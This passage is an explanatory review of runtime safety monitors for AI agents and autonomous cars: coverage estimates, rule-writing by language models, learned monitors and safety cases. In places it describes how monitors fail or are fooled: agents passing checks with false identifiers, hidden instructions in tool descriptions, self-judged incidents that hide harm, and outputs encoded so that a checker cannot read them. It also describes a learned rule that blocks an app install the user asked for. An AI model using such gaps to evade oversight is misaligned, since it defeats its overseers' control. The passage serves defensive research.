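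The operating system offers a stronger remedy for deletions because it handles every deletion, whichever program requests it. A permission that confines the agent to the project folder therefore also applies to "cleanup.py". It does not protect files inside the folder that the agent should keep, so the designer still needs a rule or a backup for those.

Mislabelled tools cause a similar problem. A tool called "preview_message" might send the message. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor whose rules use labels on each step, such as whether it is irreversible and whether it touches sensitive data. When they applied the monitor to records from another benchmark, they had to infer these labels from keywords. It did worst on smart-home tasks, partly because the labels did not capture enough about what the devices do.

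The model and the tool's supplier should therefore not make the final decision on these labels. The host can assign them after testing the tool, and treat the actions of any unlabeled tool as irreversible. Jin and colleagues also recommend checking where a tool came from and letting the user review what it can do, because a tool description can contain hidden instructions to the model.

Even a correctly labelled tool can have effects that the monitor never observes. A refund might trigger an email and change the customer's loyalty points on another company's server, while the monitor receives only the reply "success". Receipts from the other services would reveal these effects, but only after the email has been sent. If the host can neither observe nor undo a tool's effects, it makes sense to require approval before the call.

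### Taking identity and state from an independent source

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that a monitor's check can pass when the model supplies false identifiers. The remedy is to take identity and state from a source the model does not control.

Kamath and colleagues do most of this in a rule for looking up orders. Before the agent may read an order, three things must be true:

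- The agent has already called the tool that finds a customer by email address, and the call succeeded.
- The customer whom the tool returned is the owner of the order, according to the database.
- The order exists.

The monitor reads the order's owner from the database, so the model cannot supply it, but the email address still comes from the model. A successful search shows that an account with that address exists, but not that the person in the conversation owns it. If customers log in, the shop can verify this by giving the monitor the customer number from the login session.

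Sah and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which they have not tested, that requires every identifier in a call to have appeared in an earlier tool result. This would block an invented order number, but not another customer's real order number that appeared in a search, so the monitor would also need the ownership check.

The agent must also be unable to change the source. If it can edit the payment method on an order, it can do so before issuing a refund to make the refund rule's first condition pass. The payment company's record of the original charge would be a safer source.

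Agent-C checks each call while the model is still writing it. A *solver*, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, checks the call and the session history against the rules. If the call would break a rule, the model has to write a different one. On τ-bench, agents built on models with downloadable weights followed the policies in 38 per cent of cases on average without a monitor, 82 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

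The perfect score is largely due to the design, since Agent-C lets through no call that breaks its formal rules. The score shows that the enforcement works, but not whether the rules cover every harm. More surprisingly, the monitor did not make the agents less useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent.

### Harm spread over permitted steps

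Some harm can't be detected from any single tool call. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to the workspace. Each step is routine, but together they make a confidential document public. A monitor that judges calls one at a time may allow all three. Hossain and colleagues classify *VeriGuard* (2025), which generates verified code to make agents safer, as a system that inspects individual calls.

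A monitor can catch harm that builds up over several steps if it keeps records of the session. Hossain and colleagues had the NEXUS monitor record four things for each session: the sensitive items the agent has accessed, the permissions it has used, its unsafe attempts and its total cost. They wrote 120 test sessions, including 95 in which harm built up over several steps. With the records, the monitor caught all 95 critical steps, compared with none without them, and raised no false alarms in the 25 harmless sessions.

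The result is this clean partly because the same researchers designed both the sessions and the records. It still shows that the main problem was that the monitor lacked the information to apply the nine rules, not the rules themselves.

The monitor's memory must also last long enough. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to £50 without approval, and the agent makes twelve refunds of £45 to one customer. Each is within the limit, but the total is £540. A limit of £100 per session would stop the third refund. But if the customer spreads the refunds evenly over six sessions, each session totals £90 and the monitor never intervenes. The running total should therefore be stored in the customer's database record instead of the session history.

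A monitor that remembers earlier actions for longer raises more false alarms. If a rule forbids all outside messages once the agent has read a confidential file, the agent can't send even a harmless meeting invitation for the rest of the session. The monitor could instead search each message for text from the file, but the agent can easily paraphrase it.

### Tasks for which nobody wrote a rule

Permit-only rules help with software agents, as they do on a runway or a road. The simplest version is to give the agent only the tools its job requires. A refund agent with no deletion tool and no way to run code can't delete the customer database.

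A rule can also list the permitted arguments for an action. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot, with a rule that lists the objects onto which the robot may pour liquid, such as a houseplant. The rule stops the robot from pouring water onto a laptop even though nobody listed laptops as a danger, and it alone covered 96 of the risky scenarios. With the full set of rules, the robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The drop would be larger in a job with more varied requests.

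A list of tools does not help when the same calls serve both good and bad purposes. For example, delivering a parcel and stalking someone can both involve finding a person's address. Hossain and colleagues ran NEXUS on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks that often need the same tools, and gave it the tools but not the user's request. It flagged 70.5 per cent of the harmful tasks. Only 50.8 per cent of its alarms were correct, which means that it also flagged about 68 per cent of the harmless tasks and could hardly tell the two groups apart. A monitor for such cases has to take the request into account, but a user who lies about their purpose may still get past it.

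### Rules written by a language model

Experts need a long time to find hazards by hand with methods such as HAZOP or STPA, and an agent may have hundreds of tools. Several researchers have therefore used language models to write the rules.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested this in the most detail. AIR's rules resemble AgentSpec's, but their conditions are written in ordinary language, for example that a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected folder. After each tool call, AIR selects the rules for that tool, and the agent checks its environment to judge whether a condition holds. If one does, the agent follows the rule's instructions for limiting the damage, such as deleting the copy, and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

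The researchers first wrote rules by hand, then had GPT-5 write a second set from examples of risky tasks and used it without corrections. They counted detections only in runs where the agent caused an incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Hand-written rules | Incidents detected | GPT-5's rules | Incidents detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 | 25 | 542 of 567 (96%) | 25 | 471 of 557 (85%) |
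| Simulated household robot | 250 | 31 | 143 of 143 (100%) | 20 | 143 of 149 (96%) |
| Uses a web browser | 210 | 24 | 44 of 47 (94%) | 25 | 39 of 44 (89%) |

GPT-5's rules came fairly close to the hand-written ones, with the largest difference in code. One rule can cover about 30 of the coding tasks because the benchmark groups similar tasks together. Tasks in a real workplace would probably not be grouped so neatly.

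The researchers describe three kinds of mistakes in the machine-written rules. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that did not cover other metal objects. Others were too vague, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire. Still others required something impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

Unlike the monitors described so far, AIR checks after the call and has the agent judge its own incidents. Because it checks afterwards, it can remove a copied file but can't take back a file that the agent has posted online. Because the agent judges itself, a misunderstanding that caused the harm could also hide it, which is a common-cause failure. Using a different model as the judge would reduce this risk.

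The hand-written rules raised no false alarms on 50 safe robot tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. But the browser agent failed to complete 27 of its 35 tasks, so it may not have reached many of the steps where a rule could have misfired. The checks also made safe tasks take about 40 per cent longer.

Wang and colleagues found similar weaknesses when OpenAI's o1, an older model, wrote AgentSpec rules. Its 25 rules for code caught 87 per cent of the risky programs in tasks it had not seen. They missed some deletions of important system files because they protected only the files named in the examples. When given a vague instruction to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that forbade all pouring, including watering houseplants.

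A mistranslated rule is dangerous because it runs without any error message. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Kamath and colleagues had better results when they asked leading models to write Agent-C rules. The difference may come from the models or from the task, since a rule about one tool is much shorter than a description of a whole planning problem. Either way, a person should read each rule and, as with any new rule, test it on recordings before it is used.

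### Learning from past runs

Another way to extend the rules is to learn from what agents have already done. SHE learns new written rules, NEXUS adds a learned risk score to fixed rules, and DreamGuard learns to predict danger without any written rules.

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simple set of safeguards: instructions to the model, a list of rules, a policy for each tool and a memory of unsolved failures. The agent attempts some tasks, and a second language model examines the failures, identifies which safeguard was responsible and proposes a small change. SHE keeps the change only if safety improves and the agent completes at least as much useful work as before.

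The researchers used 15 tasks for learning and another 185 for testing, each in a normal version and under five kinds of attack. Without safeguards, 34.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. The starting set of safeguards, which people had designed, cut this to 8.6 per cent, and 20 rounds of learning cut it to 5.5 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the starting set. On tasks without an attack, the agent behaved unsafely 25.7 per cent of the time before learning and still did so 19.8 per cent of the time afterwards.

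A risk of this approach is that a learned rule reflects the judgement of whoever labelled the failures. In one case, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app to a phone, and the agent searched the app store and tried to install one. The benchmark counts this as unsafe, so SHE learned a rule that the agent may recommend apps but not install them. Many users would call that a false alarm, since they had asked for the download.

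In the main test, GPT-5.5 both proposed the changes and judged the results, so the test could have favoured changes that suited GPT-5.5's judgement. But when DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the changes instead, the rate of successful attacks was even lower, at 4.3 per cent. The learned safeguards also cut the harm score on AgentHarm from 19.8 to 9.8 per cent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

NEXUS uses learning more sparingly. Its nine rules and a search for sensitive arguments do nearly all the detection. A simple statistical model then estimates the risk of the whole plan from nine features, such as its length and cost, and helps the monitor choose between blocking the plan and asking for confirmation. On 128 artificial test plans, adding this model raised the share of correct responses from 37 to 64 per cent but did not change which plans the monitor flagged. On 564 records from another benchmark, the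 full system caught seven more unsafe cases than the rules alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

DreamGuard is a neural network that keeps a summary of the run so far. For each proposed call, it predicts how the summary would change, and estimates both the danger of the call itself and the danger that has built up. During training, a step that comes *k* steps before the harmful one gets a target score of

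e^(−(*k* − 1)/*ρ*),

up to a maximum distance, where *ρ* sets how quickly the score falls. If *ρ* is 2, the step just before the harmful one gets a score of 1, and a step two places earlier gets 0.37. The network thus learns to raise its estimate as harm approaches.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, where danger builds up gradually. They then tested it on unseen runs from SafetyDrift and on three other benchmarks without any adjustment. The table compares these results with those of the other two systems.

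| System | Test | Unsafe cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHE | 185 tasks, normal and under attack | No figure; successful attacks fell from 34.6% to 5.5% | No figure; useful work under attack rose from 38.7% to 47.6% |
| NEXUS | 200 plans written without reference to its rules | 94% | 16 of the 35 plans it should have allowed (46%) |
| NEXUS | 352 AgentHarm tasks, without the requests | 71% | About 68% |
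| DreamGuard | SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| DreamGuard | AgentDojo (mainly hidden instructions) | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| DreamGuard | Agent Security Bench (direct and indirect attacks) | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| DreamGuard | ASSE-Security (data leaks and misuse of access) | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The tests differ too much to rank the monitors, and each monitor's results depend heavily on the test. DreamGuard missed about one unsafe run in 27 on the benchmark it had trained on and about one in four elsewhere. Its false alarms also rose, although Lin and colleagues expect adjusting the thresholds for each new setting to help. Even the 9.8 per cent false-alarm rate on ASSE-Security would mean interrupting 98 of every 1,000 safe runs.

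A person can trace each NEXUS alarm to a named rule, a suspicious argument or the risk score. In the test with 200 plans, GPT-4o made better decisions than NEXUS but took about 1.2 seconds for each, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS. NEXUS could therefore check every call and send only the doubtful ones to a language model, but harmful calls that NEXUS approved would never reach the language model.

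### Why blocking unsafe steps does not make a task end safely

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a booking to another day. The agent cancels the old flight, which the rules permit, then tries to book the new one with a voucher that the rules exclude. The monitor correctly blocks the second call, but the customer now has no flight. Blocking a call is harmless only if the earlier calls have left a safe state. The agent should have secured the new seat first, and a monitor that sees the whole plan before the first call could have required this.

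Sah and colleagues measured how often tasks end both correctly and without a violation. They used the airline and retail tasks from τ-bench and two fairly small models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters. The same model planned the task, made the tool calls and checked each one. In the retail tasks, the larger model's checker blocked 94.1 per cent of the calls it should have blocked. Yet with the policy rules in the checker's instructions, the agent completed 21.5 per cent of these tasks, and only 0.6 per cent without a violation. Without a checker, it completed 21.2 per cent, all with at least one violation. The highest share of tasks completed without a violation, for any combination of model, checker and task type, was 5.3 per cent.

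One reason is that the first figure is per call and the second is per task, and a task counts as unsafe if the monitor misses even one forbidden call. If an agent proposes ten forbidden calls during a task and the monitor has an independent 94.1 per cent chance of catching each, it will catch all ten only about 54 per cent of the time.

The agents also repeated themselves or stalled after nearly 85 per cent of interventions, rather than finding a permitted way to continue. The experiment let a call through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 of 1,980 monitored runs, so it had little effect on the results. Allowing more attempts would not have helped much either, because the checker gave the same reason every time in those 28 runs. The extra planning and checking used two to nearly three times as much text as the unmonitored agent.

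These results don't show that monitored agents must fail. Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding rests on a single study. The models were also weak, completing fewer than three in ten tasks even when violations didn't matter. On the same benchmark, Kamath and colleagues' agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed about three-quarters of its tasks while following the policy. The two studies define violations differently, but the size of the gap suggests that a stronger model and exact rules make a big difference.

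A monitor can also help an agent recover by explaining why it rejected an action. In an example from Sah and colleagues, an agent tried to change a booking before checking the customer's identity. The rejection message specified the missing check, so the agent asked for the details and completed the task safely. The researchers recommend that monitors also return a permitted next step with each refusal.

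Choosing the right response is difficult, though. In the test with 200 plans, 40 needed revision, but NEXUS never requested a revision. It requested confirmation for 25 of them and allowed the other 15. When the agent has no permitted way to continue, the host should undo the completed steps where it can and give a person a full list of the rest.

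## Measuring coverage and stating a safety claim

Anyone who relies on a monitor, whether for a car or for a refund agent, needs to know how much harm it prevents. Monitor coverage, the share of hazardous situations that the monitor detects and averts, is the product of three probabilities:

- *Rule coverage* is the chance that at least one rule applies to a hazardous situation.
- The *detection rate* is the chance that the signals reveal the violation in time, given that a rule applies.
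- The *fallback success rate* is the chance that the fallback averts the harm, given that the monitor detects the violation in time.

If these are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, monitor coverage is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.77.

Out of 1,000 hazardous situations, 100 have no rule. The signals fail or arrive too late in another 45, and the fallback fails in about 85 of the remaining 855, so the monitor averts about 770. Perfect signals would raise monitor coverage only from about 0.77 to 0.81, because they don't help when there is no rule or the fallback fails. Perfect rules alone, or a perfect fallback alone, would raise it to 0.855.

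Suppose the controller creates one hazardous situation every 10,000 miles. With this monitor, the car would have an accident about every 43,000 miles, and perfect signals would raise that to about 53,000. For the monitor to avert 99 per cent of the hazardous situations, each of the three probabilities would have to be about 0.997.

The words "given that" in the definitions matter because detecting more violations can change how often braking works among those detected. Suppose better sensors reveal the 45 violations the monitor used to miss, but all of them occur in heavy snow, where braking averts only half of the accidents. The monitor then averts an accident in about 792 of the 1,000 situations, not 810.

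### Testing the three factors

Engineers can't estimate rule coverage from tests built from the same hazard list as the rules. If the list omits flooded roads, the tests omit them too. Every test then has a matching rule, and the estimate is 100 per cent however many hazards are missing.

The tests therefore need hazardous situations from another source, such as incident reports, other companies' recalls, or a team that hasn't seen the rules. Even then, a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 45 of 50 independently collected situations have a rule, the estimate is 0.90, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 0.97. With the other two factors unchanged, monitor coverage could range from 0.67 to 0.83. The interval is also valid only if the sample contains each kind of situation about as often as it occurs in practice.

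*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) suggests how much the source of the tests can matter. In one comparison, programs' own checks missed 39 per cent of 57 failures under developer-written changes, but 59 per cent of 111 failures under blind changes. The size of the gap is uncertain because a few changes accounted for most of the failures.

To measure the detection rate, engineers can run the monitor on recordings for which they know what was on the road, or inject sensor faults. They have to count a late detection as a miss. For example, a car doing 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, so it must detect a stationary obstacle at least 2.5 seconds before it would reach the obstacle at that speed. Injected faults also have to resemble real ones. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, note how hard it is to choose a representative set of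 faults.

The fallback needs tests from the states in which the monitor would trigger it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robot arms in *RESCUE*. They saved the complete state of each run every few steps, restarted the robot several times from each saved state, and tried different responses. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a saved state from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if it carried on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused and backed away before trying again, raised this to 34. In the other 32 runs, no alarm, however well timed, would have given the robot an even chance with either response. In some other settings, the scripted recovery made success less likely.

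All of these failures were tasks that ran out of time, so the numbers are weak evidence about injuries. The method should work in any simulator that can save and restore its whole state.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated the effect of false alarms when the response is to stop and restart the task. Even if a detector detected every failure immediately, unnecessary restarts would waste more than early stops saved once false alarms exceeded 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of good runs. Monitor coverage leaves out false alarms, so it should be reported with a second figure. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for the whole system: the safety the monitor adds, the remaining hazard, and the loss of availability.

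### Why coverage depends on the controller

It is tempting to measure monitor coverage once and reuse it. The accident rate is

hazard rate × (1 − monitor coverage),

so after each update, engineers would only have to measure how often the new controller creates hazards. But this works only if monitor coverage stays the same, and a change in the controller can change it.

Popov and Strigini describe a checker for a program that calculates the sine of *x*. The checker raises an alarm if the answer is greater than 1 or clearly greater than *x*. For *x* = 1, the correct answer is 0.84. If a bug in one version of the program gives 1.3, the checker catches it, but if the next version gives 0.2, the checker misses the error because 0.2 passes both tests. Coverage of these errors has dropped from 100 per cent to zero, although the checker has not changed.

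### Five stages of one simulated driver

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error, and they saved it at five stages of training. They used the same monitor with all five versions. It tracked objects across LiDAR scans with conventional software and braked when the car was going too fast for its distance from an object. The controller used other sensors.

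The researchers defined 150 trips through a simulated city. They combined each trip with four traffic levels and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. If the monitor could have braked earlier, a false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never reached the hazard, and the researchers would not have learned whether the monitor could prevent that crash.

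The second and fifth controllers were the two safest without the monitor. The table compares them.

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Second | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Default | Fifth | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Second | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.130 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Fifth | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.147 |
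| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | Second | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.192 |
| Twice both | Fifth | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26 per cent less than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18 per cent more when both ran with it. Both differences had the same direction at every traffic level, though in default traffic with the monitor, the fifth controller crashed only 4 per cent more than the second, which is small enough to be chance.

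Terrosi and colleagues explain that the second controller's mistakes happened to be ones that the monitor was good at correcting. Their figures for twice the vehicles, scaled up to 10,000 kilometres, make this easier to follow:

| | Second controller | Fifth controller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes without the monitor | 6,900 | 5,100 | −1,800 |
| Crashes that the monitor averts | 5,175 | 3,060 | −2,115 |
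| Crashes that remain | 1,725 | 2,040 | +315 |

Much of what the fifth controller learned was how to avoid crashes that the monitor would have averted anyway. That alone would have lowered monitor coverage without making the car less safe. But the controller also got into more situations that the monitor couldn't handle, and this made the car less safe.

The accident-rate formula also shows how far monitor coverage can fall before an update makes the car less safe. With 26 per cent fewer hazards, coverage could have fallen from 0.75 to about 0.66, but it fell to 0.60. Engineers who reused the second controller's coverage would have underestimated the fifth's crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over the four traffic levels.

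The monitor did make every version of the car safer. With the monitor on, the fifth controller was also safer than the first, third and fourth, so the result depends on the second being an unusually good match.

Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to apply elsewhere. Their car crashed every few kilometres, which no real product would do. In their set-up, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them, whereas hard braking on a real road can lead to a collision from behind. They also counted scraping a fence the same as hitting a group of pedestrians. The experiment is an early proof that the effect exists. It doesn't show whether the effect is common, but anyone making a safety argument can no longer assume that it is rare.

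Training the controller on the monitor's alerts would plausibly make the problem worse, because the controller would learn to avoid mainly the situations that the monitor already detects.

### Later tests

The closest later test is in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot arm had to put a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model judged from a camera image whether it had succeeded. In one type of failure, a "hover", the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. The robot learned only from successes that the simulator confirmed, and the judge stayed the same.

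Over 20 repetitions, training raised the success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 per cent. The judge accepted 31.1 per cent of hovers as successes without training and 50.0 per cent of the remaining hovers with training. Most of the remaining hovers were below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

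Coverage therefore fell, as in the driving experiment, but undetected hovers also dropped, from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of attempts, because hovers had become rare. Guan and colleagues caution that the main result comes from one task, one judge and one camera position. Their training method may also have contributed, since it used the same height settings for releasing the cube and for holding on to it. They recommend reporting both the share of failures that the judge misses and the number of misses per attempt, since either figure alone would mislead.

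Changes to the machine itself can also invalidate a monitor. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten obstacles. Its monitor kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance,

*mv*²/(2*F*),

where *m* is the vehicle's mass, *v* its speed towards the obstacle and *F* its braking force. The researchers then changed the mass and the forces without telling the monitor. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle was heavier. At the lowest braking force they tried, a quarter of the original, the true braking distance was four times what the monitor calculated. Updating the monitor's values removed the collisions in every configuration. But somebody has to know that the brakes have worn or the load has grown before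 they can update anything.

### Measuring controller and monitor together

The controller and monitor should be tested together after every update to either one, and after any change to the brakes, sensors or other hardware they depend on. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends a combined check of detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible. It also warns against raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions, because this can hide a decline in safety.

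In a simulator, engineers can repeat the replay method with each new controller. They should collect the hazards that the new controller creates, because it may have learned to avoid those the old version created. They should decide whether to release the update by comparing the complete system's accident rate with the previous version's.

The same applies to software agents. Suppose a monitor checks every call to the deletion tool, and the agent's developer switches to a newer language model. The new model makes fewer bad deletions overall, but it tends to delete files by running scripts, which the monitor doesn't inspect. Monitor coverage falls even though the model has improved, and tests of the model alone wouldn't reveal the drop.

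Joint testing gets harder as the controller gets better, because there are fewer hazards to measure. If a new controller creates 20 hazardous situations in a long test and the monitor averts 18, the estimated coverage is 0.90, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. To get more cases, engineers can start simulations just before a difficult moment, but they must then estimate separately how often such moments occur.

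### Proofs under stated assumptions

Since testing can't establish very low accident rates, some researchers want to prove safety instead. The AI safety researcher David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, argues that this is feasible for cars as long as the proof states what it assumes. ("Modulo" here means "apart from".) His design has four layers:

- The car's programs run on a small operating-system core for which engineers have proved that certain errors can't happen.
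- Ordinary reliability engineering supplies failure rates for the sensors.
- Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules behind the following-distance formula, defines what the car must do to avoid causing an accident.
- Simple, verified code blocks any output of the driving network that would break those rules.

The conclusion is conditional. If the sensors are right and other road users keep to the rules, the car won't cause accidents.

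Manheim's post originally claimed that such cars would only *have* accidents if their sensors were wrong. A commenter he calls Oliver strongly objected that even if every sensor works, the road may be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software may misread the road layout. In Oliver's view, RSS proves things about a toy world, and the dispute is over whether those proofs carry over to real roads. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, such as for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car. He regards slippery roads as a job for ordinary engineering analysis, whose results then become assumptions of the proof.

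They also disagreed about pedestrians. Oliver thought RSS more or less assumes that pedestrians follow the rules too. Manheim pointed to the original paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), under which a car must brake even for a pedestrian who doesn't have priority, if the pedestrian entered the road at a safe distance.

That rule would have covered the fatal crash in Tempe. The Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian about 100 metres away, roughly four times the distance the car needed to stop. The rule was adequate, but the assumption that the car perceived its surroundings correctly was false.

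Manheim also told Oliver that safety can't mean that no harm ever happens, because an AI system would have to control everybody to guarantee that. This is a fair defence of his narrow claim, but a claim about fault is different from a claim about harm. Terrosi and colleagues counted every crash, whoever was to blame, and that number probably matters more to pedestrians. Fault can also be hard to assign. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city could have salted.

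Another objection was that the code around the network would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly, or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Jackson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about monitors with simplified perception. Manheim thinks the code would be simple because it would mostly have to limit speed and check distances. But this is simple only once the distances are known, so perception is still the hard part.

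A commenter pointed out that a language model could encode a forbidden answer in a form that the checking code can't interpret. Manheim replied that the code can reject anything it can't interpret. This permit-only rule would also block some harmless output.

Dietterich accepts that the approach works for known hazards but concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because no system can measure its own ignorance perfectly. Manheim agrees with this as a general statement, but compares his aim to writing code without known security flaws, which is worth doing even though an attacker can still trick an employee into revealing a password.

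By the end, Dietterich and Manheim nearly agreed. Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", and Manheim retitled the post accordingly. A proof can remove doubts about a monitor's logic, for example whether braking at a given distance is soon enough. It can't raise rule coverage, because hazards without a rule are outside the proof.

### Listing the doubts in a safety case

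Engineers can record the assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) published templates of such arguments for autonomous systems, including one for a monitor and one for later changes to the system. A case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers break it down into parts that evidence can support or refute. They must list any claim they assert without justification as an assumption.

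The templates also include a place for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. If the claim is that the fallback works 90 per cent of the time, a rebutting defeater would be a fleet log in which it worked in only 12 of 30 emergencies. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, for instance that all the braking tests took place on a dry track. The claim may still be true, but the tests do not justify it for wet roads.

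For the monitor with a coverage of 0.77, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule applies to 90% of hazardous situations | 45 of 50 situations collected by a separate team had a rule | The team worked from the same accident database as the rule writers | Collect new situations from another source |
| The signals reveal 95% of these violations in time | Recordings with known obstacles | The recordings contain no fog | Record in fog, or exclude fog from the operating domain |
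| The fallback averts harm in 90% of detected cases | Braking tests from realistic states | The test car had new tyres | Repeat the tests with worn tyres |
| The results apply to the current controller | The version number matches | A software update since the tests | Measure controller and monitor together again |

Developers can respond to a gap in coverage by adding evidence or narrowing the safety claim. Excluding fog from the claim is honest, but the car then has to recognise fog and stop driving in it, which is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

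Bloomfield and colleagues suggest finding defeaters by looking for thin testing, personal bias and hazards missing from the case. Reviewers can also write a counter-case to argue that the claim is wrong. There is no agreed way to turn the remaining doubts into a single number, so engineers usually have to judge whether each doubt still matters.

Test results can support a stronger claim when engineers already have a strong case that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* hours without one likely, whereas testing alone gives only even odds of another *n*. Engineers might reach that confidence in a small, verified monitor, but may not in a machine-learned controller.

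A defensible claim for the example monitor would read roughly: "On dry and wet roads without fog, at up to 50 km/h, with controller version 12 and tyres above the wear limit, the monitor averts about 77 per cent of hazardous situations. Uncertainty in rule coverage alone gives a plausible range of 67 to 83 per cent." Because the claim states its conditions, anyone can check whether they still hold.

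An organisation also has to employ people to do the checking. In his comment on Manheim's post, Dietterich recommends the engineer Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats safety as something an organisation has to maintain after a system enters service. He writes that the biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and turnover in the team responsible. A safety case for a monitor should therefore name the team that reviews incidents and near misses, and treat the loss of that team as a defeater too.
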